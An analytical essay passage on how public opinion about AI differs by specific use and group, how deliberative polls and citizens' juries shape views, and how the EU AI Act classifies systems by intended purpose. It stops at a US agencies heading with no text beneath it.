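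Only two of the eight uses, general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and mental health chatbots, are generative AI. The chatbots are a doubtful case, since the researchers defined them only as potentially powered by language models. The public gave language models a score of +0.38 and mental health chatbots −0.56. The most popular benefit of the chatbots was speed, at 50%, while only 7% thought they would suggest treatments more accurately than a professional. The most common worry was the loss of human interaction, at 68%. That looks mainly like an objection based on values, although 62% also worried about misleading advice, which is a question of fact.

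Black and Asian respondents were more positive than the public about one use of AI and more concerned about another. In both groups, 80% thought language models were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. But 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. A pollster who asked these groups only about "AI" could have found them more positive than the public, more concerned or no different, depending on which use they had in mind.

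The disagreement over facial recognition is largely about who it harms. About 91% of the public thought it beneficial, and at least 30% thought it beneficial but were also concerned. More than three in five Black and Asian respondents worried that the system's mistakes would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that such systems have classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. People who agree about a system's average accuracy could therefore still face very different chances of wrongful arrest.

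Only 198 of the respondents were Black, so the margin of error for that group is at least seven points either way. The 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. The "Asian" category covers people with family origins as different as Bangladesh and China.

People on lower incomes gave lower net benefit scores for most uses, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The researchers suggest that these respondents may fear unfair decisions about loans or benefits, but they didn't test this. The share of people concerned about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% in the 2022–23 survey to 59%. The two surveys questioned different people and sampled them differently, so the figures only suggest that concern has grown. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so most were judging it from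 a description.

Low scores can also reflect unfamiliarity. Among people with few digital skills, 41% thought language models were beneficial, far below the national figure, but only 38% were concerned about them, compared with 47% nationally. Many in this group probably have no strong view of a tool they don't use, so it would be a mistake to count them as opponents.

Views on explaining AI decisions differ by age. The researchers told people that it isn't always possible to explain how an AI system reached a decision, then asked how they would trade explanations against accuracy. The most popular answer among people under 35 was that an explanation is sometimes worth having even if it reduces accuracy. Among people aged 55 and over, it was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

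### Political outlook

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, analysed opinions of the same eight uses by political outlook. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. The average net benefit scores were:

| Use | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
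|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

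Groups disagree most about AI in policing and welfare, where the state uses it to make judgments about citizens. They disagree much less about the two generative uses. A politician could more easily make a left–right issue of AI in welfare claims than of ChatGPT.

Groups can give similar scores for different reasons. The left and right give language models nearly the same overall score, and about equal shares (57% and 56%) see efficiency as a benefit. But 48% of the left worry that people will lose their jobs because of the models, compared with 37% of the right. The overall scores barely reflect this disagreement about who would be harmed. Other differences may have gone unrecorded, since the list of possible concerns about language models did not include inaccuracy or discriminatory outcomes.

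In Britain, people on the left and right are about equally likely to call mental health chatbots beneficial (36% and 35%), but more people on the left are concerned about them (68%, against 59% on the right). Eriksson and colleagues found roughly the reverse among Americans, with supporters and opponents of a use agreeing much more about its risks than about its benefits. British debates over therapy chatbots should therefore focus on the risks, while an American debate over some other use might do better to focus on whom it helps.

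Some of these disagreements look factual but may not be. On the left, 63% worry about false accusations from facial recognition, against 45% on the right. If that disagreement is factual, better data on error rates should narrow it. But views on speed and efficiency varied with the use. Authoritarians were more likely than libertarians to see speed as a benefit of facial recognition (91% to 86%), yet much less likely to see efficiency as a benefit of driverless cars (25% to 40%). Sippy and colleagues suggest that people who already like a use rate its particular advantages more highly. If so, new evidence about accuracy may change fewer minds than one would hope.

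Political outlook also predicts these scores fairly weakly after controlling for other characteristics. People largely agree about having rules, even when they disagree about the uses. Laws that prohibit certain uses and guide the rest would make 76% of the left and 70% of the right more comfortable with AI. Libertarians were keener on such laws than authoritarians, by 77% to 67%.

### Students, artists and translators

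People's opinions of generative AI can change with their role, even when everything else stays the same. *To Use or Not to Use* (2026) reports a survey of 156 students about two uses of generative AI in the same coursework. Just over half (56.4%) thought students should be allowed to use it in assignments, but only 37.2% supported letting teachers use it to grade them. Students save time when they use it themselves, but when teachers grade with it, the teachers save time and the students bear the result of any mistake.

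The full breakdown is more revealing than the two averages:

| | Teachers may grade with AI | Teachers may not |
|---|---|---|
| **Students may use AI in assignments** | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| **Students may not** | 6.4% | 37.2% |

About two-thirds of the students gave the same answer to both questions, which suggests that their answers largely reflected a general attitude to AI in coursework. Of the 50 who distinguished between the uses, 40 favoured the one that benefited students. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, but a student could also believe on principle that a person should read what another person has written. The researchers asked only students, so their results don't show whether teachers have the opposite preference.

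Students also distinguish between their own uses of generative AI. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students at several institutions, most respondents would allow it under certain conditions. One would forbid it in exams because they test "the student's knowledge and skills, not the AI".

Heavy use also doesn't imply approval. Research from King's College London found that Generation Z use AI more regularly than Millennials or Baby Boomers, but feel it has more risks than benefits and are more likely to limit their use. This finding is about AI in general, so it doesn't show which uses they limit.

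Artists and writers face a different problem, because the person who gains from a cheap picture or text is often the client who used to pay them. Biały and colleagues found that attitudes to chatbots and image generators are mostly neutral to positive, especially among casual and creative users, but that concerns about lost jobs and the unethical use of artists' work vary by occupation. They also cite experiments in which presenting AI art through artists' concerns significantly changed public attitudes. Some people may therefore be overlooking artists' losses rather than deciding they don't matter. Clients who learn about these losses might pay more or ask for a tool trained with permission, though some might still want the cheaper picture.

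Translators have begun to make their case to clients directly. *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), an article from ITI, a British professional body for translators and interpreters, draws on the Ada Lovelace survey to argue that language professionals can become trusted advisers on when AI is appropriate. That may well be good advice, but the evidence is weak. The article cites the two-thirds of people who reported AI-generated harms such as fraud, deepfakes and false information, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can translate a contract. For each type of harm, at least a fifth of respondents also weren't sure whether AI was involved. A client would learn more about AI translation from a sample with the errors marked.

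### Lawyers and the people who might need one

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, compared the views of legal professionals and ordinary citizens on a named generative use. They asked 100 people to write a short story about how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years later. There were 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals from the European Union, and the same numbers from the United States. The writers had to spend at least 25 minutes on the story and promise not to use a chatbot. (Nineteen withdrew their stories after detection software flagged them and the researchers got in touch.)

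The researchers sorted the risks into five broad categories and the benefits into four, then counted how many categories each story mentioned. The totals were:

| Writers (25 in each group) | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 23 | 14 |
| EU legal professionals | 30 | 23 |
| US citizens | 27 | 27 |
| US legal professionals | 21 | 25 |

Citizens and legal professionals mentioned nearly the same number of risks, 50 and 51 respectively, but emphasized different ones. Citizens, especially in the EU, wrote more about losing the human element in settling disputes. American citizens often feared bias and a decline in the quality of justice, which American professionals seldom mentioned. Citizens also raised the vagueness of AI's answers. Professionals wrote more about lost jobs, revenue and reputation. Twelve of the 50 professionals imagined AI assigning cases or handling other office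 work, which no citizen did.

The stories describe different kinds of harm, which is why an assessor should ask both groups. An EU citizen imagined a legal tool, trained on the internal documents of large Portuguese law firms, that gave better strategies to clients with more money. Poorer clients were at a disadvantage even though the tool may have been working as its makers intended. A US legal professional imagined a tool that summarised an asylum seeker's statement and played down what had happened to her. A paralegal trusted the summary and the asylum claim failed, although someone with the original statement could have caught the error.

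Worries about human contact are mostly about values, but tests could help resolve the writers' disagreement over whether AI would make legal advice better or worse. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that citizens raised issues that technology developers had not prioritised, but they had no sample of developers for comparison. With only 25 stories in each group, the counts are best read as a list of concerns to investigate.

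### Technology workers and the public

The best direct comparison of technology workers with the public predates ChatGPT. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online master's programme in spring 2021. Most of the students already worked in computing, though only about 12% worked directly in AI. The survey covered six uses of AI, none of them chatbots: medical diagnosis, driverless cars, the automation of work, personalised news and products, predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

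The technology workers supported the use of AI 1.17 points more than the public did on a five-point scale. The two groups differed more on whether AI would benefit them personally (1.04 points) than on whether it would benefit society (0.82), so part of the disagreement seems to be about who gains. For example, the technology workers strongly supported automating work, while the public was divided. In 2021 few programmers had reason to think their own work would be automated, so a new survey might well find them less enthusiastic.

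Four values also helped to predict the public's attitudes to AI: individualism, belief in equality, aversion to risk and distrust of technology. Technology workers differed from the public on all four, as well as in age, income and sex, so their support can't be attributed simply to knowing more.

The technology workers' support varied greatly from use to use, but the public's was much the same across all six, which counts against the idea that naming a use brings out disagreement. In the Ada Lovelace survey, by contrast, the public's scores ranged from well above zero to well below it. One possible reason for the difference is that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues described each use with one argument for it and one against, which may have made the answers more alike. Inattentive respondents don't explain the pattern, because it remained when the researchers left them out. Some people may need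 to know more about a use than its name and two sentences before they can form a separate opinion of it.

Experts have remained more optimistic than the public in the chatbot era. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a Pew comparison of more than 5,000 American adults with over 1,000 experts who had published on AI. The experts were significantly more optimistic, particularly about medical care, education and the economy.

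### What journalists and researchers blame

People can agree that a harm exists and disagree about its cause. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, compared 28 news articles, opinion pieces and policy reports with 91 research papers. They recorded which problems, causes and remedies each one named:

| | Public writing | Research papers |
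|---|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as unemployment or pollution | 75% | 40% |
| Stereotypes and other misrepresentation | 43% | 68% |
| Remedy: regulation | 46% | 5% |
| Remedy: changing how developers build AI | 43% | 86% |

(The paper's own discussion puts the number of research papers that recommend regulation at zero, but its count shows five.)

Nearly all the public writing cited current policies and institutions as a cause, and three-quarters of it also cited historical discrimination. In the research papers, the most common explanation was biased training data, and a third of the papers gave no cause. The two explanations are compatible, since historical discrimination may have biased the data. But developers are responsible for fixing biased data, whereas legislators and employers are responsible for fixing unequal access to schools or jobs.

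Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose their texts. All the papers came from computing, where researchers would be expected to recommend technical fixes. Neither set of texts is a direct measure of Black people's opinions, because only 14 of the 91 papers involved Black communities in the research and journalists chose what to include in the articles. The Ada Lovelace survey, in which four in five Black respondents saw language models as beneficial, helps correct for this, though it covers Britain and most of this writing is about the United States.

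More than half of the papers (54) dealt with racial and gender bias in models that produce text or images, while only seven looked at education. One of the news articles reported that teachers' false accusations of handing in AI-written work were over twice as common among Black students as among white or Latino ones. Testing a model for stereotypes about Black people would not reveal that harm, because the harm comes from how a teacher treats a student who may not have used a chatbot at all.

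### Asking a model to imagine the stakeholders

Recruiting patients, nurses and regulators is slow, so some researchers have tried simulating them. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list nine stakeholders for each of three uses, then used language models to predict which risks would apply to each stakeholder. They counted a conflict whenever the predictions for any two stakeholders differed, which happened for 66% of the risks in fraud detection, 56% in driverless cars and 21% in medical diagnosis.

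These figures aren't rates of human disagreement, because no human stakeholders took part. The measure also exaggerates conflict. If nine simulated stakeholders agree about a risk, but the model gives each one a wrong label 10% of the time at random, the chance that at least one label differs from the rest is about 61%, which is close to the two higher figures. The researchers tried to remove unstable answers by rewording each description several ways and keeping only the risks that came up every time. That rule could itself create a conflict if one rewording missed a risk for a single stakeholder.

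Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, for example, simulated patients did much better with chatbots than real people did. Simulation is more useful for drawing up a list of people to consult. For the medical tool, GPT-4o's list included nurses and patients' families, whom a hospital might have forgotten to ask.

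## Whether a narrower question improves the debate

A doctor and a translator can argue about "AI in hospitals" for an hour before they discover that one means chatbots and the other means software that reads scans. Naming the use would have saved them the hour. Whether it would also have given them a better argument depends on what counts as better. An observer could look for four signs of a productive debate:

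- People mean the same thing. If they describe the tool, its users and the people it affects separately, their descriptions match.
- They can say what would change their minds, in terms that somebody could check.
- They move when they see relevant evidence, and in the direction it points.
- They reach a decision that someone can carry out, such as "a translator checks every Somali document".

The list excludes agreement because the doctor and the translator could do all four and still vote differently if they hold different values. It also excludes moderation because a person who opposes a use completely may be right.

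Naming a use almost guarantees the first sign. When Pew asked Americans what "AI" brought to mind, no single answer reached 30%. Evidence is needed to tell whether the other three signs are present.

### Ten uses and 197 people

Mun and colleagues collected some of the best evidence on what would change people's minds. They showed 197 US adults of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds five short descriptions of AI each. For 100 of them, the AI did a job: lawyer, primary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer, or the official who decides who is eligible for government support. The other 97 saw personal uses related to health, from suggesting healthier versions of favourite foods to giving medical advice before a visit to the doctor.

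Participants said whether each AI should be developed, whether they would use it and how sure they were. They also completed one sentence giving their reason and another giving a condition that would reverse their view. The next table shows the average answers for six of the uses as percentages. The researchers also weighted each opinion by confidence to give a score from −5 (a certain no) to +5 (a certain yes), and the last column shows how widely these scores were spread.

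| AI as | Should be developed | Spread (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 2.2 |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 3.1 |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 3.8 |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 4.1 |
| Lawyer | 52% | 4.0 |
| Primary school teacher | 38% | 4.0 |

The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons, after checking it against 100 answers that people had labelled. Some participants weighed benefits and harms, citing benefits such as giving more people access to medical advice. Others stated a rule, such as "a human touch is 100% necessary" in a primary school. For IT support and nutrition, the uses with the least disagreement, participants weighed benefits and harms in more than 90% of answers. Rules were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), which also had the least support.

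After allowing for the other features of their answers, people who gave a rule were about 24 percentage points less likely to approve of a use. They were also more confident in their judgment. The survey can't show whether the rule led people to reject the use or whether people who disliked the use then looked for a rule. Either way, naming the use led people to discuss consequences mainly where they already agreed.

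The conditions people gave for changing their minds are more encouraging. How well the tool works came up in 53.3% of the answers, effects on society in 42.3% and the way people use it in 31.8%. An answer could mention more than one. For the five jobs, effects on society came first. Hardly anyone wrote that nothing would change their mind. The paper gives the share as 0.02%, but that would be less than one of the 985 answers, so the true figure is probably 2%.

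Some conditions would help a debate much more than others. One participant would accept the eligibility official if it only screened applications and left the decisions to people, which a government office could arrange. Another would turn against the medical adviser if it often failed to diagnose correctly, which researchers could check once somebody had set an acceptable error rate. A third supported an AI lifestyle coach unless "it caused harm to even one person", a standard that no widely used product could meet.

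The form also prompted people to name a condition by giving them the opening words "should not be developed if" to complete. Nobody then showed them that the condition had been met, so it's unclear from the survey whether they would have changed their minds.

Opinions also varied with who was answering. Women and other participants who weren't men were about 15 points less likely than men to approve of a use, and the gap was wider for the five jobs. Frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less so. People who had often faced discrimination were less willing to see AI do the five jobs.

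The study's main limitation here is that Mun and colleagues never asked anyone about AI in general. The same 197 people might have given equally clear reasons and checkable conditions if asked the broad question. The survey shows that people can reason about named uses, but not whether naming the use helped them do so.

### Asking what happens without the tool

An earlier survey by some of the same researchers did ask both kinds of question. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 US adults whether an imaginary product called Tech-X, much like a present-day chatbot, should exist, and whether a far more capable successor should. Each participant then listed tasks for the technology and picked the one it would change most. For that task, participants described the benefits, the harm that misuse or failure could do, and what people would gain and lose if nobody ever developed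 it. They gave a verdict on their chosen use only after answering these questions.

Asking what people would lose without a tool makes them think about the baseline, and it seems to reveal what their verdict depends on. People who saw more harm in *not* developing a use were more likely to approve of it, and this link was stronger than the link between approval and the harms or benefits they saw in developing it. For example, two participants who considered AI that takes over grocery shopping both saw that people would lose some help with a dull chore without it. The supporter thought people would rely less on technology without the AI, while the opponent thought they would "go outside and interact in society", which is a benefit of going to the shop rather than a fault of the AI. Someone chairing a school or hospital meeting could also ask "What would we do instead?", which takes only a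 minute.

The verdicts themselves barely changed: 86.1% said Tech-X should exist, and 83% said their chosen use should be developed. The published percentages allow a finer count:

| | Approved of their chosen use | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Said Tech-X should exist** | 231 | 23 |
| **Said it should not** | 13 | 28 |

Only 36 of the 295 people, or 12%, gave different answers to the two questions. In some surveys opinion varies widely from use to use, but here the participants chose their own examples, and few people who like a technology will pick a use they hate. The comparison isn't a fair test of narrowing the question, because everyone answered the general question first and the narrow one after a long exercise on harms and benefits, which may itself have changed some minds. The researchers also didn't measure whether people's reasons were better for the second question than for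 the first.

### Juries and deliberative polls

Surveys record what people think on their own. To see whether people respond to evidence and reach usable decisions, researchers have to let them hear experts and argue with one another.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that spends several days hearing witnesses, deliberating and voting. In February 2019, each jury of 18 people spent five days on whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. They considered the question for four uses, none of them generative, and chose among three imaginary systems for each. The combined votes were:

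| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate | No explanation, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Any single answer to the general question would have gone against a large majority of jurors on at least one use. Jurors reasoned that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, but a patient matched with a kidney mainly needs the match to be right. One group compared the kidney match to the lottery, where winners don't need to know the order in which the balls came up.

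The narrow questions also led to a broad principle. According to HERC, a health research centre, a majority of jurors concluded that an automated decision generally needs no explanation in situations where a person wouldn't usually give one. Organisations can apply this principle to uses the juries never discussed. Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the findings when writing guidance for organisations.

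The contrast between the uses may be partly due to the witnesses. The witnesses for the medical uses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while recruiters and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two. Jurors might have cared more about accuracy in recruitment if they had met someone a bad system had turned down. The two juries disagreed about recruitment after hearing the same evidence. Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to the middle system, while Manchester split evenly among all three. Nobody published a vote from before the hearings, so the results don't show how many jurors changed their minds.

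Deliberative polls measure how people's views change after discussion. The organisers survey people, have them discuss briefing papers and question experts, then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll that Stanford University ran with Meta in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed detailed proposals for how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys but took no part in the discussions.

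The researchers compared how opinions changed in the two groups on 36 proposals. The differences were statistically significant on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in each country, so the American result is modest. The largest change in both Brazil and the United States was on letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Compared with the control group, support fell by 1.1 points in Brazil and 0.6 in the United States on a ten-point scale.

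One German result shows why the control group matters. Participants became slightly less willing to let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person. But support fell considerably more in the control group, which hadn't deliberated, so the discussion seems to have slowed the decline.

Over the weekend, the share of people who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by between 7 and 21 percentage points, depending on the country. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the group's opinion tended to shift towards a position after participants expressed support for it. The link was stronger when they justified the position well, but not when their arguments were novel. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people respond to good reasons as well as to other participants' support for a position.

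A later forum shows how discussion can turn an objection into a condition. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in November 2025. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Regulators can check whether a company has built in that approval step.

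### Explaining how something works

Narrowing might help because it makes people think about how something would work in practice. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on political policies. People tend to believe they understand everyday things such as toilets and locks until somebody asks them to explain how these work, a bias called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the same illusion supports strong political opinions.

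In one experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax, and then explained step by step how two of them would work. After explaining, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among those who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, views became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3.

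In a second experiment, 112 people either explained a policy or listed reasons for their position on it. Only those who explained the policy became more moderate. In a third, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could donate to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

The result was attractive because any teacher or committee chair could use the method for free, but later studies haven't reproduced it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice and the third once, with between 306 and 405 people each time. Participants again admitted to understanding less after trying to explain, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in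 *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who had set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions, the opposite of the original effect. Explaining policies doesn't reliably make people kinder to their opponents either. *I know that I know nothing* reported a hint of reduced prejudice among political moderates in a first experiment, but it disappeared in a larger one.

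The part of the finding that has been replicated could still be useful. A school governor who tries to explain how an AI tutor would teach fractions may realise that she doesn't know what it does when a child demands the answer. She can then find out, whether or not her opinion softens. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. So a meeting about the tutor should probably begin with how it works, before anyone has to defend a position.

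Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's co-authors, has since examined the difference between arguing from outcomes and arguing from sacred values. In a summary for the Sydney Symposium, he reports that people who see an issue in terms of sacred values are less willing to compromise and quicker to feel outrage. If so, a narrow debate is most likely to end in deadlock over teaching and law, the uses that drew the most rules from Mun and colleagues' participants. A chair could steer everyone back to harms and benefits, but that would silence a real objection to get a compromise. It would be fairer to record the disagreement as one about values and settle it by a vote.

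None of the policy experiments was about AI, and none compared a broad question with a narrow one, since all participants considered specific policies. The experiments are relevant to one possible reason why narrowing the question might work, but they offer little evidence that it would bring opponents closer together.

### Whoever picks the example

A company that wanted to show public support for AI could commission a poll about AI nutrition planners and report 93% approval, while a teachers' union could ask about AI schoolteachers and report 38%. Both would be asking precise questions and reporting the answers honestly, but a reader who saw only one poll would be worse informed than someone who saw the results of a vague question about AI.

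The wording of the example matters too. Mun and colleagues described their professional uses as jobs that an AI would do in place of a person, but most of their personal uses as help for someone. Average support was 59% for the professional uses and 84% for the personal ones. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between replacing people and helping them, rather than between work and private life. An AI that helps a teacher mark spelling tests might have received much more support than an AI teacher.

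Asking about a specific use also tends to make people think as customers. In Second Raven's survey, those who had considered only effects on individuals were far more favourable to AI than those who had also thought about society. The organisers of a debate can strengthen this tendency without meaning to. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's two guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question obviously covers the concerns of a translator who expects to lose work to an agent.

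The 2023 poll raises the same concern. Its proposals were grouped under 12 questions, and none dealt with electricity, lost jobs or the copying of training data. Over the weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. The rise may reflect better knowledge, or it may reflect a weekend spent on a product's features with little attention to its wider harms. Outside academics and charities vetted the materials for the 2025 forum. This guards against slanted answers to the questions on the agenda but does less about questions left off it.

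People cannot judge some uses purely as customers, however. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that considered using AI to share out electricity during shortages, when supplying one street may mean cutting off another.

Organisers can reduce the bias without going back to the general question. They could let supporters and critics each nominate half the uses, then choose among them by lot. Each description could name the people who are affected by the use but did not choose it. Participants could also judge each use in bulk as well as singly, considering a million AI-written menus alongside the one in the café.

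### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to debate either AI in general or a named use, then measured the quality of the debate. The polls with control groups don't test this either. For example, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from October 2025, compared 254 people who deliberated with 340 who didn't, so it can measure the effect of deliberation but not of a narrower question.

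A suitable experiment would be well within the reach of the organisations that run these polls. Researchers would divide volunteers at random into groups of six. Half the groups would discuss whether generative AI does more good than harm and what should be done about it. Each of the others would discuss one named use, drawn by lot from a list that supporters and critics had compiled together. Every group would have an hour, a trained chair and a briefing of the same length. The researchers could then check the four signs:

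1. Before the discussion, each person describes the tool they have in mind and the people it affects. Readers who don't know anyone's views count how many descriptions within a group match.
2. Afterwards, each person writes down what would reverse their opinion, and other readers judge whether anybody could check it.
3. Everyone then gives an opinion on a use that no group discussed, such as a chatbot for mathematics practice. They read one of two real trial results, a good one or a bad one, assigned at random, and answer again. The more the two sets of readers move apart, the more they are responding to evidence.
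4. Each group writes a recommendation. An official who would have to carry it out reads it, without knowing which kind of question the group had, and says whether she could act on it.

Groups with a named use will almost certainly do better on the first measure, so the case for narrowing depends on the other three. If officials could act on 50% of the general groups' recommendations and 70% of those from groups with a named use, about 90 groups of each kind would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require 1,080 people, fewer than took part in the 2023 poll.

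Groups given a named use could easily reach clearer decisions without considering electricity, lost work or copied training data. The researchers should therefore also ask every group to list the harms it considered, and count how often these three came up. Testing a further 90 groups, each given a named use and a paragraph on how much that use contributes to these harms, would show whether a better briefing is enough to make groups consider them.

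## What happened when laws classified AI by use

The European Union based a law on judging AI by its use, and the US government applies a version of this approach to its own agencies. Colorado is about to apply another to employers, banks and landlords. Their experience shows how hard it is to list dangerous uses in advance, and what happens when companies and officials classify their own uses.

### How the EU sorts uses

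The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose, as stated by the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The Act bans a few uses, including most uses of AI to read the emotions of workers or pupils. It classifies other uses as high-risk. Some of these involve AI that keeps regulated products, such as lifts, safe. The rest are listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing.

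A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Providers check their own compliance for nearly everything in Annex III, and only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, whose users must know they are dealing with a machine, and to AI-generated content, which needs a machine-readable mark, while spam filters have none of these duties.

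Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. It might perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, or polish work that a person has already finished. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers decide whether they qualify, but they have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration, and the Parliament and member states refused. Without registration, regulators might never learn which companies had exempted themselves.

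A tool's purpose can also change after its sale. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company can also become the provider by selling someone else's high-risk system under its own brand or substantially modifying it. The rule is reasonable because the original provider can hardly manage the risks of a use it never planned.

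### Tools that didn't fit the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal was designed for AI systems with a specific purpose, but general-purpose models have many uses. Member states had begun drafting provisions for these models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its popularity made the problem urgent.

Under the original proposal, a small firm that built a hiring tool on a large company's model would have been responsible for the tool, but would have had no right to know how the company had trained or tested the model. The duties attached to hiring also would not have covered the copying of training data or a model's ability to help hackers.

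Lawmakers therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models to the final law, published in 2024, so a law designed to regulate uses also covered models before any of its duties applied. Developers have to give technical information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

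A later amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), went beyond intended purpose in another way. It bans AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools intended for this purpose, but also tools sold as something else, such as photo editors, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

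Whether a user breaks the ban still depends on their purpose. A photographer who brightens holiday pictures with an unsafe editor doesn't break it, even if the company that sold the editor does. This is a sensible way to deal with misuse that a provider didn't intend but could have predicted. However, legislators added the ban only after "nudification" apps had spread, so the original list didn't help the people in the images those apps produced.

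### The EU's position in December 2026

The same regulation, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbot disclosure, and marks on content from new AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marks on content from older systems, and the ban on non-consensual sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
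| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were missing and national authorities weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

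The rules for models, a late addition, have therefore applied for more than a year, while the rules for hiring tools, which were central to the 2021 proposal, have yet to start. The model rules also lack official standards, but the Commission has pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Although the delay doesn't prove that judging uses is unworkable, it shows that listing them is easier than the next step, working out what adequate oversight or accuracy means in practice.

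Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has gained time without fixing the problem.

The regulation also protects systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives sellers a reason to keep an outdated model in service. The exemption may not last long for makers of generative tools, though, if regulators treat replacing the underlying AI model as a significant design change.

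### How US agencies classify themselves

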